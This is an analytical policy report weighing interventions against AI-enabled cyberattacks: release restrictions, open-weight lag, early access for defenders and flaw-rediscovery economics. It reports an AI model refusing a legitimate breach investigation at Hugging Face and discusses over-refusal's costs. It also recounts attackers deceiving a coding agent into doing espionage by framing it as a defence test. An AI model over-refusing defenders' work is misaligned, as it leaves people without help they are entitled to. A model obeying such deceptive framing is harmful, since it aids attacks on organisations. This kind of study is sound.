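*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

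### What refusals and lost access cost defenders

Anthropic has described who lost access in June but has not estimated how much defensive work stopped. The earlier estimate for Project Glasswing valued engineers' time at $200 million a year, or about $10 million for 19 days. If the engineers lost half their productivity, the loss was about $5 million. It may have been smaller, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, which is only slightly weaker than Mythos 5 on cyber tasks.

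The loss to everyone else was probably larger. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If just one million of them each lost two hours of work worth $50 an hour (figures invented for illustration), the cost was $100 million.

A refusal can also hinder defenders while they are responding to an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that Opus refused because of its cyber safeguards, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model. Investigating a break-in involves reading malicious code and retracing an attacker's steps, which a filter can misclassify as preparing an attack. Hugging Face had specialists who could run another model in-house, but a hospital in the same position might have had none.

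Vetting defenders before an emergency reduces this drawback, because a defender who has to apply for access during a break-in will probably get it too late.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer's restrictions matter little once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. The delay before that happens, called the open-weight lag, is therefore the best available starting point for estimating how much time a restriction gives defenders.

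In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used the same simulation in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag using Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests.

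| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | About 5 months |
| First complete run of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Less than 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for Kimi K3 come from comparing release dates. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to finish it was Mythos Preview, in April. The strongest closed models finished it in six or seven of ten attempts.

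Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run its own commands, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. An attacker who needs a new browser exploit would therefore have to wait longer for a suitable open model than an attacker who wants to move through a weakly defended office network.

On other security work, open models may not lag behind closed ones at all. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a benchmark of threat-intelligence tasks. The two best open models matched or outscored the two strongest closed ones, and one did so at less than a tenth of their cost.

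AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its estimate of 4 to 7 months suggested the gap was closing. Barry's figure for a newer model is at the upper end of the 4 to 7 month range, which makes a steady decline less certain. AISI also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a lag of 6 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have been due between early October and early November 2026.

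Closed models have kept improving. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, running without their safeguards, had beaten AISI's hardest simulation in every completed run. The simulated network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. So even if the lag stays at six months, the next window will protect defenders from more dangerous abilities than the last one did.

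#### Finding a flaw without a frontier model

One result suggests that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders no extra time. In an independent test, all eight open models identified one of the most publicized flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The test involved one known flaw. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, because the model also has to dismiss all the harmless code around it. If a program has 100,000 routines and a small model wrongly flags 1% of them (invented figures), an attacker has to sort through 1,000 false alarms to find one real flaw. Identifying a flaw is also easier than writing an exploit for it.

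*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* shows how much expertise can make up for a weaker model. A model below the frontier found all nine flaws when it used tools that experts had built around it, and none when it worked alone. Those tools took months to design. A well-funded government team could do that work, so restrictions probably slow such a team only a little. An ordinary criminal gang would find it much harder, at least until somebody shares the tools.

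A release date also doesn't show when attackers can use a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the open-weight lag, the time skilled attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time defenders need to obtain one and use it legally. An attacker can buy a stolen account the same day. A hospital may need a contract, a privacy review and new hardware, so a restriction could delay the hospital longer than the attacker.

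### Estimating harm under different release conditions

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to put a dollar value on these choices. They divided global cybercrime into ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each type, they estimated how many extra attacks AI would enable in a year, how many of those would succeed, and how much each successful attack would cost.

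The estimate for ransomware against large companies starts from 50,000 attempts a year and adds an assumed 10%, or 5,000 attempts, for public access to a model like Mythos Preview. The assumed success rate for these extra attempts is 60%, because Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is $12 billion a year. The extra harm across all ten types totals $67.9 billion.

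They then multiplied the result by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model. Public access through the developer's service has a factor of 1. Open weights have a factor of 2, because attackers can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Safety filters reduce the factor to between 0.45 and 0.60. The factor for vetted access ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for the most capable governments, which can pose as legitimate customers.

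| Release condition | Extra yearly harm if baseline harm is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
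| Developer's internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. The figure comes from a California law that defines a catastrophic risk partly by $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it is only a rough benchmark for yearly harm from many small attacks. The total for public access exceeds it at every baseline, even with filters. The total for vetted access stays below it, but by a small margin. At the $500 billion baseline, it would exceed $1 billion if vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as they assumed. At the $1 trillion baseline, 1.6 times as much would be enough.

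The authors acknowledge that their exposure factors are guesses. Nobody has published the audits needed to check them, such as one measuring how often criminals pass identity checks. The $500 billion baseline is also uncertain. It comes from a survey of earlier estimates, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure in the table is proportional to this baseline.

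About 73% of the $67.9 billion also comes from crimes that have little to do with advanced hacking: phishing, payment fraud, common malware and ransomware against small companies. In the same calculation, a model that could never complete The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion in harm. If weaker models are already public, restricting one like Mythos Preview can therefore prevent at most the remaining $18 billion a year, and less if attackers find a substitute.

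The calculation also leaves out what AI does for defenders. If defensive AI canceled half of the harm from the simpler attacks, the total for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. That is still far above the reference level, but the size of the drop shows why these figures are not enough to determine whether a restriction does more good than harm. For example, a filter that prevented $5 billion in attacks but also $6 billion in defensive work would look like a success in this table.

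Anterola and colleagues base their main proposal on capability instead of dollars. They want every developer to add stronger safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones even once under fixed test conditions. In April, OpenAI's own rule required safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risks and chose to restrict Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 would also meet the proposed threshold because it succeeded once, but safeguards do little to restrict a model that anyone can download and modify.

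### What defenders fix during the delay

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would let attackers find 1,000 flaws, each of which would cause $1 million in losses before anyone patched it. Suppose also that without a restriction, attackers would find every flaw before defenders did. A restriction keeps the model from attackers for six months while vetted defenders can use it, and costs developers and honest users $200 million.

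| Share of flaws fixed on users' systems in six months | Losses averted | Losses averted minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$200 million |
| 12% | $120 million | −$80 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $0 |
| 50% | $500 million | $300 million |

If defenders fix nothing, attackers find the same 1,000 flaws six months later and cause the same damage. Open-source maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Glasswing reported by November, and the restriction still loses money if defenders fix only that share. The true figure would be worse, because many users do not install patches promptly.

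An interruption like the one in June leaves defenders less time to fix flaws during the delay. If they would have fixed 50% of the flaws at a steady pace over six months, losing 19 days of work reduces that to about 45%, which adds $52 million in losses.

Restricting a model's release can prevent harm even if nobody patches anything in the meantime, because some attacks don't rely on unpatched flaws. For example, if a model would help a gang break into more companies each month with stolen passwords, keeping it from the gang for six months prevents six months of that added damage.

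The fixes in the example also require both early access and a restriction. If attackers got the model on the same day, defenders would have no head start, and if nobody outside the developer could use it, there would be few fixes. Crediting the full $500 million to each measure therefore counts it twice.

### Who should have to wait?

AISI makes the basic case for restriction when it describes the lag as time to prepare. A developer can loosen a filter later but can't recall a model once it has published the weights, so when the danger is uncertain, there is some value in starting with restriction, which the developer can reverse.

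Closed models also let developers watch for attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that the operation was a test of defenses, then had the agent do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

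That case counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers will avoid closed models because developers monitor them. But it also supports Saxe's alternative of making strong closed models widely available while watching for abuse and responding quickly. Saxe argues that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers and can test their own software before releasing it, but these advantages help only if defenders use them.

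Saxe is more worried about restrictions on American open-weight models. If US companies leave that market, organizations in democracies could find themselves running Chinese models that execute commands on their servers, which Saxe considers far more dangerous than giving attackers a better tool. This danger is plausible but very hard to estimate. It also matters little for filters like Fable 5's, which apply to a closed model.

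In July, Saxe pointed out that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction had not arrived. That argument has since weakened. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a run of critical disclosures in October, including PHP2Shell, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But disclosures alone don't show that losses occurred, and Lambert takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

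Ferren objects mainly to the wasted time. The White House had planned for American organizations to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models, but its own order interrupted that work. Ferren cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind. The 19 days without Fable 5 would be 8% to 21% of that lead. Ferren would accept some attackers gaining access if many more defenders did too, but does not oppose every limit. In the same article, Ferren supports tighter controls on advanced chips and on attempts to copy American models, and asks the government to make such decisions openly and consistently.

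#### Countries cut off from access

Most countries had little access to lose in June. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the order, notes that Glasswing's main partners were mostly American companies. AISI had access to Mythos Preview and the European Union had been offered it, but most governments and central banks had neither access nor an offer. They knew the model could find flaws in software they relied on, but they could not check for themselves.

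The order showed that even countries with access could lose it overnight. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other leaders at a G7 summit that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

Few countries can solve this by building their own AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They recommend that other governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share resources with their neighbors and keep open-weight models as a backup. They also point out that most of the exposure is still in the future, since basic security failings account for most successful break-ins. A government with a small budget might get more protection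 from replacing old firewalls than from building a national AI model.

Allies who cannot use a strong model leave flaws unfixed in networks that connect to those of the country imposing the restriction. If they turn to Chinese open-weight models instead, the restriction will have produced the dependence that Saxe fears.

### The five estimates

These estimates are for safeguards and vetting on one Mythos-class model. The model is closed, and the restriction lasts six months, until attackers can get an open-weight equivalent. Competitors' similar models have their own safeguards.

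| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $200 million | $50 million to $1 billion | Assumed |
| Delay (D) | None | 0 to 2 months | Inferred from Fable 5's launch |
| Share addressed (s) | 3% | 1% to 14% | Inferred from a model built on assumptions |
| Reduction achieved (r) | 60% | 20% to 95% | Assumed, with limited test evidence |
| Substitution (σ) | 80% | 40% to 95% | Assumed |

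The cost includes $100 million for honest users' time, assuming 100,000 of them each lose ten hours at $100 an hour. Another $20 million pays 200 people, at $200,000 a year each, to spend six months building safeguards and vetting applicants. The remaining $80 million is the developer's lost profit. A complete withdrawal like the one in June could push the cost toward the upper end of the range.

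The restriction works from the day of release, although developing the safeguards can delay the release. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues attribute $18 billion in harm to advanced break-ins at large companies, which is 3.6% of their $500 billion baseline. The estimate here of the share addressed is slightly lower than that because they leave out defensive AI. The upper end of the range covers all the harm they attribute to AI, including phishing.

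The reduction is higher than the 45% they assume for filters against these attacks, since Fable 5's safeguards did well in testing. It is well below the 99% they assume for vetting, because the public can still use the filtered model. Substitution is higher than for any other intervention because attackers can turn to other companies' models, open-weight models with expert-built tools, stolen accounts, or the methods they used before AI.

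With baseline harm of $100 billion a year, the restriction would avert $180 million over the six months, slightly less than it costs. With baseline harm of $500 billion, it would avert $900 million, or 4.5 times its cost. If open-weight models caught up in three months instead of six, both benefits would halve, but some of the cost, such as building the safeguards, would stay the same. Substitution affects the benefit even more. At the lower baseline, the benefit is $540 million if σ is 40% and $45 million if it is 95%.

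These totals include only the attacks prevented during the six months. They leave out the lasting benefit of defenders fixing flaws in that time, which the estimate for early access already includes.

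## Whether fixing flaws leaves attackers with fewer ways in

Early access, open-source funds and rewrites all help remove flaws, and a release restriction gives defenders time to fix them. The value of these interventions depends on whether fixing a flaw prevents harm. It doesn't if attackers would never have found the flaw, or if they can get in just as easily another way.

### The argument for leaving flaws alone

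In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws did any measurable good. If a researcher is the first to find a flaw and reports it, the software's maker releases a patch, and criminals learn about the flaw at the same time as everyone else. They then attack people who have not installed the patch. The resulting damage can be called public harm.

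If the researcher stays silent, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw. A few criminals would then use it secretly, causing private harm, until somebody noticed. The public harm would follow anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces expected harm only if:

Probability of rediscovery × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

If the public harm is $10 million and the private harm is $5 million (invented figures), reporting the flaw makes sense only when a criminal has more than a two-thirds chance of finding it.

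Rescorla tried to estimate the chance that two people will find the same flaw from the pace of discovery. If researchers are using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer as a program ages. If the pace never falls, the supply is practically endless, and two people will rarely find the same flaw. Rescorla examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, and found no clear decline in the pace for any of them. When Rescorla pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, the pace declined, but slowly. The fitted curve implies that half of the flaws would remain after about 2.8 years. Rescorla thought even this was too optimistic, because the newer programs in the data had not existed long enough to have any old flaws.

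As the paper acknowledges, automatic updates weaken Rescorla's argument because they reduce the public harm. But AI can increase that harm by helping criminals exploit a flaw before people install the patch. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws, ran commands on a first victim's system in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

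### Does the supply run down?

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated Rescorla's test with better data. They traced each flaw through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusually high priority. If OpenBSD had shown no improvement, less careful projects probably wouldn't have improved either.

The study covered 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 of which had been in the code from the start. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The best-fitting statistical model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40.

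The supply of original flaws did seem to run down, but people took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Nobody recorded how hard people looked, so some of the decline could have come from less searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing flaws at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a fall in fixes may partly reflect less work.

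Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both programs, although newly written code was not clearly safer than before. They warned that their figures for recent releases might be too low because people were still finding flaws in them. Mozilla's later experience supports that warning, since Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox in 2026, after years of apparent improvement. Researchers can find all the flaws that one search method can detect, but a better method can then reveal more to both them and attackers.

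In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved that a defender will eventually block every possible attack on an AI system if the number of possible attacks is fixed, each round of testing has some minimum chance of finding each one, and every repair works and lasts. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of blocking them all. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender will eventually block any particular one but may never have blocked them all at once.

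Most software is closer to the second case, because developers keep adding code. Repairs can also fail, as the first PHP2Shell patch did. Writing new code in a safer language, as Google did for Android, slows the arrival of new flaws.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Other researchers measured rediscovery directly. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. At least two people had independently reported 14 (7.7%) of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited anyone. The true rate was probably higher, because this method counts only reports that arrived while Microsoft was preparing a patch, and it misses flaws found by criminals, who do not report them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the rate at 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the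 Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android.

The research organization RAND studied a stockpile of secret flaws and got a lower figure. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered about 5.7% of them after one year and 40% after 14 years. Lillian Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines this rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose, so it excludes any that a second attacker found and kept secret.

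These studies show that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but they do not prove Rescorla wrong. At a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, reporting a flaw reduces harm only if secret attacks would cause about seven times as much damage as public ones, a threshold that falls to 1.5 times at a rate of 40%. The long-term rate is more relevant for software that people use for many years.

The earlier estimates for early access and the open-source fund assumed that a program would find 20% of the flaws attackers would otherwise have used. If it found only RAND's 5.7%, the reduction achieved (r) by early access would fall from 3% to less than 1%. The 20% assumption is reasonable only if AI has made defenders' searches much more thorough than they were during RAND's study, or has made attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws.

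#### Searching with similar models

The second possibility was already under discussion in 2004, when Thor Lancelot Simon argued in a mailing-list debate with Rescorla that people with experience in a field tend to think in similar ways and therefore find the same bugs. Rescorla called the extent of rediscovery an open question. Ozment later listed similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. Two copies of one AI model are probably more alike than any two human experts, and models from different companies may share many tendencies because they were trained on much of the same text. The duplicate reports sent to Linux's security list and the double discovery in PHP fit this explanation, though neither shows how often rediscovery happens.

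Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, of which defenders find 1,000 and attackers find 100 (invented figures). If both sides search at random, defenders will have found about 10 of the attackers' 100 flaws. If similar models limit both sides' finds to the same 2,000 flaws, defenders will have found about 50. The same amount of defensive work then blocks five times as many of the attackers' discoveries.

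This strengthens the case for early access, because defenders who search first are more likely to find what attackers would find later. It also makes a backlog of unpatched reports more dangerous. If a defender found a flaw using a widely available model, an attacker can probably find it with the same model.

### Attackers ignore most flaws

VulnCheck found in 2026 that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the value of a repair program depends heavily on which flaws it fixes.

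Suppose each of the 140 dangerous flaws would cause $1 million in losses, and a team can fix 1,000 flaws at $5,000 each, or $5 million in total (invented figures). If the team chooses at random, it will fix about 14 of the dangerous flaws and avert $14 million in losses. If it can rank the flaws well enough to include half of the dangerous ones, it will avert $70 million for the same price. A second team fixing 1,000 of the remaining 9,000 at random would avert only about $8 million.

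Defenders can make good guesses about which flaws attackers will use by using criteria like those behind CISA's newer patching deadlines. Lists of flaws that attackers have already exploited are more certain but come too late to protect the first victims.

Some of the other 98.6% of flaws might have caused serious damage if nobody had patched them in time, and attackers may be using others secretly. The 1.4% exploited share can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. If AI doubled the number of recorded flaws by finding only trivial ones, the share would halve while attackers did as much damage as before.

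Flaw counts also leave out some improvements. Ozment and Schechter note that OpenBSD's developers added protections, such as randomized memory allocation, that make a flaw less dangerous without removing it.

### Where blocked attackers go

A repair that stops a real attack may only redirect the attacker to another way in, so each estimate includes substitution (σ). Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from how attackers already get in. In the Sophos data, stolen passwords caused about as many ransomware incidents as software flaws did, so a gang that can no longer exploit a firewall's software may still log in to the same firewall with a stolen password. Attackers can also trick people, though a gang that is good at breaking into networks may not be good at deception.

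These figures are evidence that attackers have alternatives, but they don't measure how many would switch or how much they would earn. One way to estimate σ is to compare what attackers earn from exploiting flaws with what the same amount of work would earn them using their next-best method. Suppose a gang earns $10,000 from a week of exploiting flaws and could earn $6,000 from a week of using stolen passwords (invented figures). If victims' losses are proportional to the gangs' income and every gang switches, σ is 60%. If a quarter of the gangs give up because they lack the contacts to buy passwords, σ is 45%. The 50% assumed for early access, the open-source fund and rewrites is a judgment of this kind. If σ were actually 80%, each would avert 60% less harm.

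Attackers can also switch to another flaw, so σ depends on the share of usable flaws that defenders have removed. If an attacker searches at random, finding a usable flaw takes about 11% longer when defenders have removed 10% of them, and twice as long when they have removed half. A small repair program may therefore only inconvenience attackers, while one that removes most of the flaws within their reach could make some of them quit.

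Attackers who want a particular target are less likely to quit. Bono argues that government hackers targeting valuable infrastructure would respond to better detection by switching to simpler, less powerful methods that are harder to notice. The number of attacks might hardly change even if each did less damage, so σ has to measure the harm that returns rather than the number of attempts.

An insurer could measure part of σ with a randomized trial like the one proposed for old firewalls, by comparing all claims from companies that got help fixing a flaw with all claims from companies that didn't. If the helped group's claims involving that flaw were $10 million lower, but its claims for stolen passwords and fraud were $4 million higher, σ within that group would be 40%. The full σ would be higher if some attackers had moved on to other companies.

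### When finding or patching is the bottleneck

Cosandal and colleagues modeled flaws as a queue. Programmers create flaws at a steady average rate. Defenders take a random amount of time to find each one, then patch them one at a time in the order they found them. Until they patch a flaw, each active attacker attracts others to it, uses it once and leaves.

The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below two other rates. One is the rate at which defenders discover any given flaw. The other is their spare patching capacity, meaning the number of flaws they could patch per month minus the number that arrive. (The model does not specify a unit of time, but months make it easier to follow.)

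In the baseline example, 0.8 flaws arrive each month and defenders can patch one, so their spare capacity is 0.2. The first and last rows of this table come from Cosandal and colleagues, and the others apply their formula to small changes in the baseline:

| Case | Attackers' growth rate | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
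| Discovery is 20% faster | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 26 |
| Patching is 5% faster | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 18 |
| About 6% more flaws arrive | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | No finite average |
| AI doubles both sides' capabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No finite average |

Patching is the bottleneck in the baseline, so a 5% improvement there prevents more exploits than a 20% improvement in discovery. When AI doubles both sides' capabilities, discovery becomes the bottleneck. The average flaw then lasts less than three months instead of nine, but the number of attackers grows faster than defenders can find the flaws. The average number of attackers per flaw becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.

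Open-source projects currently seem to be limited by how quickly they can patch flaws. Their maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported, so finding more would mostly have added to the backlog. Mozilla fixed everything Mythos Preview found in one version of Firefox, which suggests Mozilla was limited by how quickly it could find flaws. A funder could compare the number of flaws reported to a project with the number patched to decide whether it needs more scanning or more staff to fix flaws.

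The sudden jump to an infinite average depends on the assumption that attackers keep multiplying without running out of recruits or victims. When Cosandal and colleagues instead let attackers gradually lose interest, the average always stayed finite. They also show that defenders who must divide a fixed total speed between discovery and patching should keep the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. That rule assumes that both kinds of speed cost the same, but AI has made discovery much cheaper. They also leave out the time users take to install a patch and the possibility that attackers will move to another flaw.

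Their formulas matched simulations of at least a million flaws per setting, which confirms the mathematics but does not test the model against real attacks. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) develops a related model and lists gathering more data to validate its assumptions as future work.

### When attackers adapt to the defense

In Bono's model, where attackers learn to evade a defense, the formula for the chance of a break-in is simplest when written as odds:

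Odds of a breach = original odds × strength of attack ÷ (1 + effective defense)

As an invented example, suppose an organization has a 20% chance of a breach, or odds of 1 to 4, and buys AI security tools with an effective defense of 3. The odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Attackers then adopt AI that doubles the strength of their attacks and halves the tools' effective defense. The odds rise to 1 to 5, or about 17%. Without the tools, the chance would be 33%, so they still help, but they now remove half of the risk instead of about 70%.

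At first, buying more defensive tools makes evasion more profitable, because there is more defense to evade. Once the defense is strong enough, attacks succeed so rarely that attackers start to invest less. Bono proves that, under certain conditions, the two sides settle at a stable level of spending rather than escalating forever. The proof excludes defenses that lose effectiveness very quickly as attackers improve.

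Sharing information can help more than buying tools when an organization has many places to protect, such as email accounts, laptops and cloud servers. Suppose the organization in the example has ten such places and splits its analysts' attention equally among them, so each has an effective defense of only 0.3. Leaving aside attackers' use of AI, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Chance of a breach in each place |
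|---|---|
| No sharing of information | 16% |
| No sharing, but twice as much spending on tools | 14% |
| Each place benefits from a quarter of the information from each of the others | 11% |
| Each place benefits from all of the information | 6% |

In this example, a modest amount of sharing achieves more than doubling the budget does. But the number of places still matters. If breaches are independent, ten places with a 6% risk each have a 45% chance of at least one breach, so taking an unneeded device off the internet is still worthwhile.

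Bono conjectures, by similar reasoning, that organizations share too little information with one another. A hospital, a bank and a water utility might each notice an odd login that means little alone, but comparing all three could reveal an attack campaign. Yet each organization bears the burden of sharing its information, while most of the benefit goes to the others.

Bono takes the degree of sharing as given and assigns it no cost. In practice, organizations need staff and compatible systems to share alerts, and they may not want to reveal that someone broke in. Sharing also has limited value when attackers arrive through a trusted supplier's software, because it can reveal what they do afterward but cannot prevent the break-in. Bono does not estimate any of the model's quantities from data, so the paper gives a reason to test shared detection but no figure for the harm averted per dollar.

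## The five interventions ranked side by side

If cyberattacks cost $100 billion a year, rewriting old code averts the most harm per dollar over ten years but none in the first year. The other four are much closer together, and modest changes in the assumptions change their ranking.

### The estimates in one table

Each cell gives a low, central and high value. I marks an inference from related data, and A marks an assumption.

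| Intervention | Cost (C), $ million | Delay (D), months | Share addressed (s) | Reduction achieved (r) | Substitution (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | 100 / 250 / 500 (A) | 1 / 4 / 8 (I) | 3 / 10 / 20% (I) | 1 / 3 / 10% (A*) | 30 / 50 / 80% (A) |
| Open-source fund | 30 / 60 / 150 (A) | 2 / 6 / 24 (I) | 1 / 3 / 8% (A) | 1 / 5 / 12% (A*) | 30 / 50 / 80% (A) |
| Rewrites | 100 / 200 / 600 (A) | 24 / 48 / 96 (I) | 0.5 / 1.5 / 4% (A) | 3 / 15 / 40% (A) | 30 / 50 / 80% (A) |
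| Device order | 100 / 300 / 1,000 (A) | 1 / 12 / 24 (I) | 0.3 / 1 / 3% (A) | 5 / 25 / 40% (I) | 30 / 60 / 90% (A) |
| Release restriction | 50 / 200 / 1,000 (A) | 0 / 0 / 2 (I) | 1 / 3 / 14% (I) | 20 / 60 / 95% (A) | 40 / 80 / 95% (A) |

Of the 25 central values, eight are inferences and 17 are assumptions. None is a direct measurement, though the two marked A* include one measured component, the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix. The calculation also depends on how long each benefit lasts, which is one year for early access and the fund, two years for the device order, six months for the restriction, and until the end of the period for rewrites.

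The shares of losses addressed by early access, the fund, rewrites and the device order all depend on one estimate, that 10% of losses pass through software flaws. If that estimate is wrong, all four shares rise or fall together, and only the restriction changes place relative to the others. At 20%, the restriction would drop from third place to last.

The 10% looks reasonable against newer data. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the $500 billion estimate used here as the higher baseline. That includes about $200 billion in business losses and response costs, $200 billion taken from individuals, and $100 billion spent on defense. If Verizon's 31% figure for breaches also applies to business losses, exploited flaws cause about $62 billion a year, not far from $50 billion, or 10% of the baseline.

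That check is rough, because a breach that starts with a flaw may cost more or less than average. Datasets also disagree about the share of breaches that start this way. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites 20% and 33% from two 2025 reports. The newer 31% covers incidents up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That was before Claude Mythos Preview existed, so the current share could be higher.

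### One year and ten years

The clock starts on the day of the decision, so a long delay uses up part of the period. For the open-source fund, the calculation is:

$100 billion × 3% × 5% × (1 − 50%) = $75 million a year

The fund takes six months to have an effect, so it averts $37.5 million in the first year, half of its full-year benefit of $75 million. That is 63 cents per dollar of its $60 million cost. The ten-year estimate counts one full year of benefit, or $1.25 per dollar.

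For rewrites, the calculation is:

$100 billion × 1.5% × 15% × (1 − 50%) = $112.5 million a year

The new code takes four years to reach users, so it provides no benefit in the first year. Over ten years, it provides six years of benefit worth $675 million, or about $3.40 for each dollar of the $200 million spent.

| Intervention | Harm averted in one year | Per dollar | Harm averted in ten years | Per dollar | Plausible range per dollar over ten years |
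|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | $0 | $0 | $675 million | $3.40 | $0.20 to $17 |
| Open-source fund | $38 million | $0.63 | $75 million | $1.25 | $0.10 to $6 |
| Release restriction | $180 million | $0.90 | $180 million | $0.90 | $0.06 to $10 |
| Device order | $0 | $0 | $200 million | $0.67 | $0.04 to $4 |
| Early access | $100 million | $0.40 | $150 million | $0.60 | $0.08 to $3 |

The ranges in the last column come from combining the errors on a logarithmic scale, assuming they are independent. Multiplying all the worst values together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because errors are seldom all in the same direction. The ranges still overlap almost completely.

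The baseline for yearly losses doesn't affect the ranking, but it affects which programs are worth their cost. Over ten years, rewrites break even if losses are at least $30 billion a year, and the fund does if they are at least $80 billion. The threshold is about $110 billion for the restriction, $150 billion for the device order and about $170 billion for early access. On the central estimates, rewrites and the fund therefore pay for themselves at either baseline.

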